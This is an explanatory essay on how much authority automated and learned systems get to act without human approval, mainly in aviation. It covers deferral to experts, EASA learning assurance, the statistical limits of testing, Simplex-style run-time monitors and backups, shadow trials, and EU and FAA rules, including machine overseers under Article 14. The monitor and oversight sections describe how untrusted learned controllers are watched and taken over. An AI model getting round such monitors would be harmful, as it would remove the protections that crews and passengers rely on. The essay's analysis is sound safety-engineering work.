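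The same paper describes simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a car that blocked an unsafe lane change. It suggests that people mind less when a machine does something they failed to do than when it stops them from doing what they want. Drivers' acceptance matters for the calculation because a system they switch off cannot prevent accidents. One compromise is a soft limit on the steering, like those on Boeing's 777.

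### Learning when to hand over to a person

The model uses the same error rates for the person in every case, but a radiologist may be excellent at judging one kind of scan and poor at another. In 2018, Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, a method in which software learns which cases to decide and which to hand to a person. As *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) points out, this allocates authority over the final decision, since the person has no part in the cases the software keeps.

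*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the best rule for when all mistakes are equally serious. The software should hand a case to a person if the person's chance of being right about it is higher than the software's confidence in its best answer. If the software is 80% sure about a scan and radiologists get 70% of similar scans right, it should keep the case. If it is 95% sure but radiologists get 99% right, it should hand the case over. A person can do better than even an ideal model of the scan by knowing something the scan doesn't show, such as how the patient looks.

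Software can also learn to specialise in the cases that people find hard. To achieve this, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, train the classifier and the deferral rule together. The training data are expensive because each example needs both a person's answer and the correct one. Deferral has an advantage over prior approval because the person receives the case without a suggestion and so can't rely on a wrong one.

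When software defers a case to an expert completely, its own information about the case goes unused. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) instead let software request an expert's input and combine it with its own data. They found this more flexible than deferral in tests on synthetic and real expert data. But the software then makes the final decision, much as Waymo's cars do after asking a remote agent, so the expert advises without authority.

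### Testing a division of control before anyone uses it

Average costs don't show whether a particular division of control could ever allow a crash. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, tested this for a car following another on a single-lane road:

1. They ran a psychological simulation of a driver, which chose how hard to accelerate or brake from the gap to the car ahead.
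2. A learning algorithm questioned the simulation repeatedly and built a simpler driver model with 13 states and 52 transitions between them.
3. They treated driving as a game. The automation chose its moves, while the driver, the car ahead and errors in the sensors made theirs.
4. The verification program UPPAAL searched for a strategy that would keep the car from hitting the one ahead, whatever moves the model allowed the others to make.

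The program found a strategy in which the automation does nothing when the gap is safe, gives a hint when the risk is low, and brakes when the gap becomes critical. If it had found none, the designers would have had to give the automation more power or a better model of the driver. The same method could test a system that only gives hints. If no strategy kept that system safe, the designers would know that it needed authority to brake.

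The guarantee covers only the behavior included in the driver model, and real drivers can behave in other ways. The researchers propose checking each strategy against the full simulation and improving the model where it fails, but they had not yet applied that whole cycle. They also note that such methods usually treat the driver's mental state as known, although a real car can only estimate it from signs such as where the driver is looking.

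### Where the calculation can mislead

The system's estimate of p may be wrong. If a system is well calibrated, 90% of the dangers it rates 90% likely turn out to be real. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. Errors matter more when p is close to the threshold for acting. Retracting the speed brakes is right for any p above 4.5%, so even a poor estimate will do. Shutting down the engine without asking requires a p above 98%. If the system reports 99% when the true probability is 90%, it will shut down the engine at an expected loss of 100, when the expected loss from asking would have been 40.

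People also disagree about how to weigh the possible harms. NASA requires its systems to be as safe as reasonably practicable, which means improving safety unless doing so would worsen performance disproportionately. Everett (2026), in *An Expected Value Approach to “As Safe as Reasonably Practicable”*, notes that this special treatment of safety conflicts with standard decision analysis. Suppose we give ten times as much weight to a missed danger in the engine example, so that M is 1,000. The expected loss from acting is still 100, but the expected loss from asking is now about 128, so the system should shut the engine down without approval. But an unnecessary shutdown can also kill people. If we multiply F by ten as well, asking is best again.

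Even when nobody disputes the value of life, whether a system should act without asking depends on what the designer measures. Inagaki describes simulations of a reactor emergency in which operators and automation had to close off a leaking part of the plant. Level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which gives the operator a veto, closed off the leak fastest on average. Level 7, which informs the operator afterwards, gave the operator the least mental work.

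The person's error rates can also change once approval becomes routine. In the engine example, a pilot who approves everything has e = 0 and a = 1, and the loss from asking is 101, which is the loss from acting without approval plus a little for the delay and interruption. Designers therefore can't measure a and e once, with fresh and attentive people, and assume the rates will stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes over time.

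Small risks can also add up across a fleet. If a car makes a dangerous mistake in one of every million decisions of a given kind, its owner may never see one. But 10,000 cars that each make 100 such decisions a day will average one dangerous mistake a day. The cars also share software, so one unusual event, such as a citywide power cut, can make many of them fail together. Having the cars ask people doesn't easily solve this, because q rises for every car when they all ask at once, as Waymo found in San Francisco.

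## What must be shown before a learned system may decide on its own?

The cost model works only if designers know how often a system is wrong. A learned system has no written rules for engineers to check, so its developers need other evidence before they let it act without approval.

### Why ordinary software checks don't work

Engineers build ordinary aircraft software from written requirements, such as "climb if the projected path comes within 100 metres of the ground". They trace each requirement to particular lines of code and each line back to a requirement, which exposes unimplemented requirements and code that serves no requirement. They also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run, to find the parts that no test has reached.

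Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why neither check works on a neural network. Training sets the network's numbers, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. Coverage reveals almost nothing because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training pictures showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. A reviewer could have read every line of the program without finding this mistake.

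### What learning assurance asks for

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, a planned set of checks meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. In outline, a developer has to:

1. Declare the operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.
2. Show that the data are accurate and represent that domain, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
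3. Record how each version of the model came about, so that engineers can trace a fault to its source.
4. Measure performance on unseen data, put a numerical bound on how much worse the model could do in service, and test it with disturbances such as noise.
5. Show that the model still performs as well on the aircraft's computer as on the more powerful one used for training.
6. Monitor the system in service for signs that it is getting worse.

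The other steps depend on the first, since data can only be representative of a defined domain. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the domain, and proposes a standard set of tables for it. Tables make it harder to forget general conditions such as the weather or the time of day, but someone still has to think of less obvious things, such as traffic cones.

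Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, the American regulator, thinks a planned industry standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on testing the finished product. The FAA wants figures for the product, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Ford, who describes Collins Aerospace's work with the FAA, goes further and says, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." Ford would judge each function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network.

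That is reasonable for functions that tests can cover well. For other functions, a developer has to explain why the model should behave well in untested conditions, and evidence about its data and training is a large part of that explanation.

### Which assurance levels would EASA accept?

An assurance level sets how rigorously developers must build and check a component, based on how much harm its failure could cause. Aircraft components have an item development assurance level (IDAL), which runs from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Ground systems for air traffic management have either a software assurance level (SWAL) from 1 to 4 or an assurance level (AL) from 1 to 6, depending on the standard. In both, 1 is the strictest.

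In Issue 02, EASA said it would initially accept a component that uses supervised learning only if it contained nothing at IDAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1, 2 or 3. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, it set a stricter limit of IDAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5. EASA explained that it had little operational experience with its guidance and nobody had yet worked out how to meet some of the most demanding objectives.

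These limits apply to the harm a learned system's mistakes could cause, whether or not it needs approval to act. A system that decides entirely alone could meet them if its mistakes were not too dangerous, while one that only advises could exceed them if bad advice might lead a crew into a crash.

The draft industry standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is slightly more permissive for ground systems. It would cover learned components up to IDAL C, SWAL 2 and AL 3. It has no guidance for IDAL A or B because the working group, which includes regulators, could not agree on any.

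EASA told Halldale that the rules it proposed in November 2025 would also limit criticality at first, and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in operation. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not state whether the 2024 limit still applies.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

A developer might hope to skip these arguments by testing the system for long enough. Suppose it fails at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the developer has to test until a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of lasting so long:

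e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ r

The table applies this to the usual limits for failures on an airliner. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| IDAL | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
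| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 hours |

A single failure raises the required testing time from 3 ÷ r to about 4.7 ÷ r hours. Retraining the model changes the system being tested, so strictly the count of hours starts again. Simulators can add hours quickly, but they contain only the dangers programmed into them.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They added that running several different programs and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can show by testing that the programs fail independently. For ordinary software, regulators therefore rely on disciplined development and traced requirements instead of a measured failure rate, but a learned system lacks traced requirements.

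The table gives some support to EASA's line between levels B and C. Operating experience could back up a claim at level C within weeks, but a large fleet would need a decade to back up one at level B.

A system can also score well in tests and still fail often in use. If a vision system makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test images, we can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 3 in 10,000 wrong. At ten images a second, it could still get up to about 11 wrong an hour. Combining successive images removes many random errors, but a system that mistakes a cone for a helicopter in one image will probably do so again in the next.

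### Credit for a net safety benefit

A developer who can't prove a very low failure rate might still argue that the system would prevent more accidents than it caused. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, EASA would accept a version of this argument. If a system demonstrably made operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a fixed minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case.

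According to the essay, this breaks with past certification, which gave no credit for the lives a system might save. That slightly overstates the change. Regulators had already relaxed some requirements for Garmin's Autoland because it was meant for emergencies.

Suppose a landing system would prevent eight of every ten runway overruns but cause one new accident. Passengers would be better off, yet a rule that considered only the system's failures might keep it out of service. But both numbers are hard to establish. Developers can estimate how many overruns the system would prevent by reviewing reports of past overruns and judging whether it would have helped. They have no such reports for the new accidents, so they have to imagine how the system might cause them, and they have an incentive to identify few.

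If EASA keeps its 2024 limit and applies it after the reduction, a learned component that would have needed level B could qualify at level C.

### How a run-time monitor works

Another approach is to make safety depend less on the learned system. A run-time monitor is a simpler component that watches another system in operation and takes over if it leaves safe limits. The best-known arrangement is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

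- *An untrusted controller*, here the learned system, which normally flies the aircraft.
- *A monitor*, simple enough for engineers to check by ordinary methods, which measures whether the aircraft is still safe.
- *A switching rule*, which determines when the controller loses control.
- *A backup*, also simple and thoroughly checked, which does something safe even if it is less useful.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard from 2017, applies the same idea to aircraft. The F-16's automatic pull-up works similarly, with the pilot as the untrusted controller.

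A monitor reduces what testing has to show:

chance of harm per hour = (rate at which the learned system leaves safe limits) × (chance that the monitor or backup then fails)

If the learned system leaves safe limits once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor or backup fails in one of every 100,000 such cases, the combined system would fail about once in a billion hours. About 30,000 hours of operation entirely within safe limits would support the first figure, and ordinary assurance methods would have to support the second. As with a reactor's four channels, the real risk could be far higher if a shared cause, such as a faulty sensor, makes both protections fail together.

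How much a monitor helps with approval is less clear. Developers of ordinary systems can sometimes assign parts a lower assurance level when those parts back each other up. Issue 02 forbids such reductions inside a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that the component must meet the full rigour of its assigned level, even within a larger system.

### A monitored landing

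Suppose a learned system steers an airliner toward a runway using a camera. The monitor uses satellite navigation instead of the camera to track the aircraft's position. The backup flies a go-around, in which it levels the wings, adds thrust and climbs away. To stay clear of obstacles, the aircraft must remain within 100 metres of the runway's extended centreline.

The monitor can't wait until the aircraft is 100 metres off, because the aircraft will keep drifting while the backup takes over. It has to switch when

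x + E + vt + v² ÷ 2b ≥ 100

Here x is the measured distance from the centreline, E is the possible error in that measurement, v is the speed at which the aircraft is drifting away, t is the time needed to switch to the backup, and b is the rate at which the backup can slow the drift. Let E be 10 metres, t half a second and b 1.25 metres per second squared.

1. The learned system mistakes a road for the runway and turns toward it, so the aircraft drifts away from the centreline at 5 metres per second.
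2. The monitor allows 10 metres for measurement error, 2.5 metres for switching and 10 metres for stopping the drift.
3. When the measured distance reaches 77.5 metres, the total is 100, and the monitor disconnects the learned system.
4. The backup stops the drift within the limit and climbs away.

If the aircraft were drifting at 10 metres per second, the monitor would have to switch at 45 metres.

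### What the monitor misses

The learned system can still make a dangerous error within the permitted limits. If the runway is 45 metres wide and the wheels extend 4 metres to either side, the aircraft has to touch down within 18.5 metres of the centreline. A monitor that kept the 100-metre limit would let it land on the grass. Because the measured position can be wrong by 10 metres, a monitor with an 18.5-metre limit would have to reject any landing that appeared more than 8.5 metres off, including some safe ones. The designers would need a more accurate position measurement that doesn't depend on the camera.

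This monitor also can't detect a truck on the runway, because the aircraft could hit the truck while exactly on the centreline. AVSI, an aerospace research group, listed whether Simplex monitors could work for all machine learning as one of its research questions. They seem better suited to control than to recognition. A simple program can check whether an aircraft is too far left, but to check whether a camera has missed a glider, the monitor would have to detect the glider itself.

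Switching to the backup unnecessarily also has drawbacks. If the learned system made a dangerous error on one approach in 100,000 and the monitor switched unnecessarily on one in 200, there would be 500 unnecessary go-arounds for every necessary one. Each go-around burns fuel and sends the aircraft back into busy airspace. For an aircraft that is nearly out of fuel, a go-around could be more dangerous than a slightly crooked landing, so the backup may need more than one safe option.

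### Leaving the operational domain

A learned system may perform well in its tests and then meet conditions outside its operational domain. Some are easy to detect, because instruments can compare the wind, visibility or position with declared limits. Differences that nobody listed, such as unusual runway markings, are harder to detect.

Software can measure how much a new image differs from the training images and treat very different ones as unfamiliar. The model's confidence is a poor substitute because networks can assign high confidence to objects unlike any in their training. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned in Halldale's article that a system at the edge of its domain might make up an answer without alerting the user.

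A detector of unfamiliar images also makes errors. If it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, then at ten images a second it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Designers can require several unfamiliar images in a row before the detector raises an alarm, but it would then respond more slowly to a real problem.

### Handing control to an unprepared person

When a system detects a situation it cannot handle, its designers may want it to return control to a person. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to do so. An airliner on approach covers more than 1.5 kilometres in 26 seconds.

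A person who takes over the controls must also understand what is happening. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew did not understand the situation, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the wing stalled. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. That autopilot followed written rules, but a learned system that disconnects in unfamiliar conditions would hand over control at an equally bad moment.

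It is therefore safer for the backup to fly first and the person to take over once they understand the problem. In its paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for a "clear and workable human role" that covers training, alerting, override and recovery. A design that relies on an instant takeover would have trouble meeting that description.

### Running the system without effect

Developers can gather evidence under real conditions before the system has any authority. In a shadow trial, the system makes decisions that nobody carries out, and engineers compare them with what the pilots did. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 allows for such "shadow operations". These trials carry little risk, and a large fleet could collect hundreds of thousands of hours within weeks.

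However, a system's decisions in a shadow trial have no effect on the flight. Suppose the system would have turned slightly too far left at the start of an approach. If it were flying the aircraft, the next image would show the runway from a worse position, and the error might grow. In a shadow trial, the next image comes from the pilot's path, so the error can't build up. Engineers also can't count every disagreement with the pilot as a mistake by the system, because the pilot may have been wrong.

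At some point the system has to act, preferably where errors do little harm. Utah's prescribing pilots moved in stages from requiring approval beforehand to reviewing decisions afterward. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) similarly recommends incremental deployment, with run-time monitoring and a predictable backup.

### What has flown, and what has a certificate?

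Learned systems have already flown fighter aircraft. In 2023, learned software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take over. In June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing announced three flights in which Helsing's AI, Centaur, controlled a Gripen E fighter. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in long-range combat exercises and signalled to the pilot when to fire.

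These flights show that learned software can control a fast aircraft, but like Autoland's single emergency landing, they provide little evidence about how often the software would fail.

Civil certification has taken longer than developers hoped. Daedalean, which develops vision systems for aircraft, planned to have its traffic detection approved at level C in 2023. It planned to follow this in 2024 with level B approval for an emergency landing system that would control the aircraft directly. EASA's AI programme manager said in October 2024 that the agency's framework would allow a first Level 1 approval in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names runway overrun warning systems as candidates, followed by traffic detection. It is unclear whether EASA has approved either.

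Applicants don't have to wait for final rules, because EASA can set special conditions for a particular project. A finished standard would make this easier, but the one from SAE International and EUROCAE is late. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but by that June, ELISA (2026), an open-source software safety project, listed publication for the end of the year.

In the United States, Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on how to show that a small neural network meets existing rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a calculation that needs more computing power, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. The function is at level D, and the FAA did not accept its small role in a larger system as a reason to relax any requirements. The agreement settles what evidence Collins must provide but does not approve the equipment.

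### Do learned systems only advise?

These projects fit a common generalisation about aviation, that learned systems advise while rule-based systems act. A newer example is FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and was one of ten finalists EASA selected in September 2026 for a competition among AI systems. Its maker told users that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

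For civil aircraft with pilots, the generalisation is mostly right about learned systems but less accurate about rule-based ones. Many rule-based systems leave the action to the pilot, as TCAS does on most airliners.

Drones are a clearer exception. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller lists uses of AI that include avoiding other aircraft and detecting obstacles on a delivery pad. A drone without a pilot on board needs to act on what it detects, and some small commercial drones already use neural networks to steer around trees and buildings. A crash by a small drone usually does much less harm than an airliner crash, so its makers can deploy it with less evidence.

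The distinction also blurs when a system combines both kinds of software. Suppose a neural network detects an aircraft ahead and a written rule then turns the drone away. The rule makes the final choice, but it will do nothing if the network misses the aircraft. Developers therefore still need evidence about the network, even if they add a written rule after it.

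## What do regulators let a system decide today?

A system with good evidence behind it still needs legal permission to act, and aviation law gives authority to a person by default. Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, which contains ICAO's rules of the air, gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft". The US rule, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. It also allows the pilot to break other flight rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires.

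These rules give the pilot final authority in a disagreement, for example with a passenger or an airline manager. They don't require the pilot to approve each action beforehand, so an autopilot can follow a TCAS order without the pilot's approval. Design rules for American airliners protect the pilot's authority by requiring that each pilot have a control that quickly disconnects the autopilot. They also require that the autopilot not create a hazard if a pilot overrides it by force.

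Regulators have also accepted exceptions to the pilot's final authority. An Airbus pilot can't exceed the computers' hard limits, which the FAA approved through special conditions because its ordinary rules didn't cover them. When Autoland lands an aircraft with an unconscious pilot, the pilot still has final authority in law but can't use it. In practice, a machine may make any decision that the regulator considers safe enough, as long as an alert pilot can usually take over.

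The rule that the pilot has final authority is harder to apply when there is no pilot on board. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention bars pilotless aircraft from flying over another country without that country's special permission. ICAO has since written standards for remote pilots, who have the same final authority from the ground. Those standards do not cover aircraft whose flight no pilot can influence, so each country has to decide whether to allow them.

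### What Article 14 requires of people

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own rule about human control. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as a safety component in an electricity network. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must design such a system so that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

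- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 lets a system act without prior approval if a person is able to override it. The article requires approval only for identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. In that case, at least two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities can be exempt. The legislators therefore deliberately chose not to require approval for other systems.

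Article 14 also doesn't specify how long a person must have to intervene. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so one could argue that half a second is enough. The duty to keep people aware that they may rely too much on the system is probably the weakest of the five. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had taken a course that covered checking AI advice, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

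Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on EUR-Lex, which postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including safety components in electricity networks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

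### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

Even after those dates, Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft. The Act exempts some products, including unmanned aircraft, from most of its requirements because other EU laws already regulate them closely. The Act affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. Under this amendment, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts aviation rules about AI safety components (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*).

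At first this duty covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven more articles of the aviation law that gained the same duty in July 2026, covering areas such as crew training, aerodromes and air operations. The EU called this a technical correction, but it could affect who holds authority in the cockpit, because air operations rules set how many pilots an airliner needs.

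Taking a requirement into account is weaker than complying with it, so the Commission could consider Article 14 and still conclude that aircraft need a different kind of oversight. The Omnibus supports this reading, since it directs the Commission to respect the technical features of aviation and not to interfere with its existing authorities.

The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output, which excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as TCAS, Auto GCAS and Autoland. Regulators have certified Autoland to choose an airport and land while the pilot is unconscious. A learned system that did the same job would need to satisfy rules that Europe has not finished writing, even if it landed more safely. Treating them differently is defensible while learned systems remain harder to verify.

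### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. (An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft on which the public can comment.) They would turn the Act's high-risk requirements into detailed specifications for aviation. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article by the drone website 120mAGL, describes their scope. They cover AI at Levels 1 and 2, from software that improves a display to software that decides and acts under a person's supervision. They exclude:

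- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning in operation
- systems that combine learned and symbolic AI, if they have a high impact on safety
- AI tools that verify other systems without an independent human check

A developer would sort each hazard into one of five classes, from H1, where people could die, to H5, where the hazard has no effect. The hazard's class and likelihood then determine an assurance level from AL2 to AL6. The strictest level, AL1, is missing, which fits the exclusion of catastrophic failures.

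Within these limits, the proposal would let a learned system at Level 2 make some decisions without approval, provided the user can intervene in each one. It does not cover Level 3.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks even this goes too far. It told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that might grant AI operational authority, "even limited", where safety is critical. Its best argument is that nobody can trace how an opaque system reached its decision, which makes errors hard to find and correct. But airliners already carry systems that act without approval, and some of them make pilots safer. A ban on all AI authority would also exclude a learned system that could act only in a narrow, well-tested way. EASA's proposal to limit how much harm the system could do deals with the danger more directly.

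The proposal is not yet binding. Comments closed in March 2026, a month later than EASA had first planned, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had still not published its responses. EASA also needs a second proposal to connect the general standards in the first to the existing rules for aircraft, crews and controllers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those on air taxis, drones and controllers' licences.

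Approvals may come much later than the rules. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects the first at 3B in 2050. His account of the forecast is second-hand, and a developer with a good Level 2 system could apply sooner. If the forecast is right, learned systems on European airliners will only advise for most of the next decade.

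### Can a machine do the overseeing?

EASA's Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft of its technical guidance, covers Level 3, which the proposed rules do not. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight from the draft's opening chapters. Under remote oversight, a person at another location intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" takes the place of a human overseer. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

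Remote oversight fits Article 14 better because it includes a person. But the article requires that people be able to monitor a system and detect anomalies themselves, and a remote supervisor who sees nothing until an alert arrives can't do that. To comply, an operator would probably have to give supervisors live data on every aircraft and assign each supervisor few enough aircraft to watch.

Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the words "natural persons" in Article 14. EASA could point out that the article allows makers to build oversight measures into the system, and that oversight is meant to reduce risk. A machine can watch continuously and react in a fraction of a second. If a drone has two seconds to avoid a helicopter, another computer would protect the helicopter's crew much better than a supervisor who has to read a screen first.

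But Article 14 treats the built-in measures as a means for people to oversee the system, not as a replacement for those people. It also lists abilities they must have, such as being able to decide not to use the system. A machine overseer therefore can't satisfy Article 14 by itself, however well it works.

This does not necessarily rule out a machine overseer for aircraft, since the Commission only has to take Article 14 into account. A sensible arrangement would give the machine the decisions that can't wait and a person the slower ones, such as whether to ground the fleet after a strange incident. That person could use most of the powers listed in Article 14, but not in time to save the aircraft in that incident. The machine overseer would require the same kind of evidence as any run-time monitor, especially evidence that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the system it monitors.

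### The FAA's approach

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 14. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan, not a regulation. It treats frozen models separately from those that keep learning in use. It recommends starting with low-risk uses, working within existing aviation rules where possible, and not treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with people and organisations. It has no scale of authority like EASA's.

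The FAA and EASA agreed in June to speed up the introduction of automated cockpit technology and to align their approval procedures, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). The agreement does not specify which decisions that technology may make.

The FAA's most important proposal on what a system may decide concerns drones. Under Part 107, the agency's ordinary rules for small commercial drones, a remote pilot in command has final authority. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight, and one person can fly only one drone at a time. Delivery companies need waivers or exemptions to fly drones out of sight or have one person supervise several at once.

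In August 2025, the FAA proposed a new set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds that fly no higher than 400 feet. The drone would fly itself for the most part, and the operating company would need two kinds of staff:

- *An operations supervisor*, who is responsible for the safety of the company's flights.
- *Flight coordinators*, who monitor the drones and intervene when necessary.

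Neither would need a pilot's licence. A coordinator might tell a drone to land or return, but would not steer it by hand. The proposal therefore replaces the pilot in command with a company that is responsible for its automated fleet, much as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving cars. This makes sense if the coordinator could not fly the drone better than its software. But the company's choice of software and staffing then matters more than any one person's skill.

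Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, a drone would have to detect and give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. In many places, an aircraft without such a transmitter would have to give way to the drone. This would make the drone's task easier by limiting which aircraft it has to avoid. Many pilots reasonably objected that they can hardly give way to a small drone they can't see. The FAA reopened comments on this subject in early 2026, when it was about to miss President Trump's deadline for a final rule. Until Part 108 takes effect, companies need individual permission.

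### China's pilotless passenger aircraft

China's aviation regulator has certified a passenger aircraft that flies without a pilot. Neither the FAA in the United States nor EASA in Europe has certified a comparable aircraft. The EH216-S, certified in October 2023, is a small electric aircraft made by the Chinese company EHang. It carries two passengers, who have no flight controls. In March 2025, the regulator certified two companies, one in Guangzhou and one in Hefei, to carry paying passengers, at first mainly on sightseeing flights within approved areas.

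The approval lets the aircraft carry passengers without a pilot on board, but people choose the route beforehand, and staff in a control centre monitor the flight and can intervene. On a normal flight, the software mainly decides how to stay on the route. After a failure, it has more to decide, such as where to land if it has lost contact with the ground. The passengers can't take over, so they depend on the software and the ground staff.

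Flying the EH216-S on short, fixed routes is a good way to start, because the operator can survey the whole route and keep other aircraft away. The record from these flights will be much less useful for judging an air taxi that has to choose its own way around a thunderstorm over a city. It also isn't good evidence that a regulator is ready to trust a learned system with passengers, since an aircraft can follow a fixed route without one.

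### Could an airliner fly with fewer pilots?

Airliners in the United States and Europe must have at least two pilots. On long flights, airlines carry three or four so that some can sleep while two remain at the controls. Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault have promoted a plan called extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. A more ambitious plan, single-pilot operations, would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

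Manufacturers argue that the workload is low during cruise, that automation already does most of the flying, and that a pilot who has slept in a proper bunk will be more alert for the landing. Airlines would also need fewer pilots on long routes. Systems such as the A350's automatic emergency descent could protect the aircraft if the lone pilot did not react to a problem.

Some of this case stands up to calculation. Aviation doctors have traditionally accepted a risk of sudden incapacitation of up to 1% a year for an airline pilot. Spread over every hour of the year, that is:

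0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1 in a million per hour

If catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, the aircraft can crash in at most about one in 1,100 of these cases. During cruise, an ordinary autopilot can probably meet that limit, because it only has to keep flying until the second pilot returns. With a single pilot for the whole flight, the automation would have to choose an airport and land with the same reliability. Autoland has completed one real emergency landing, far too few to demonstrate that reliability.

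Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association, point to dangers other than illness. They argue that a second pilot catches mistakes, shares the work when something goes wrong, and notices if a colleague is falling asleep. Someone who has just woken also needs time before they can think clearly. In the Air France accident of 2009, the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected, and he returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later. The aircraft had already stalled, and the crew never regained control. The accident only partly supports the unions' case, because two pilots were at the controls and neither corrected the stall.

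A pilot alone in the cockpit can also crash the plane deliberately, and the plan would leave one person alone there for hours on an ordinary flight. In March 2015, a Germanwings first officer locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

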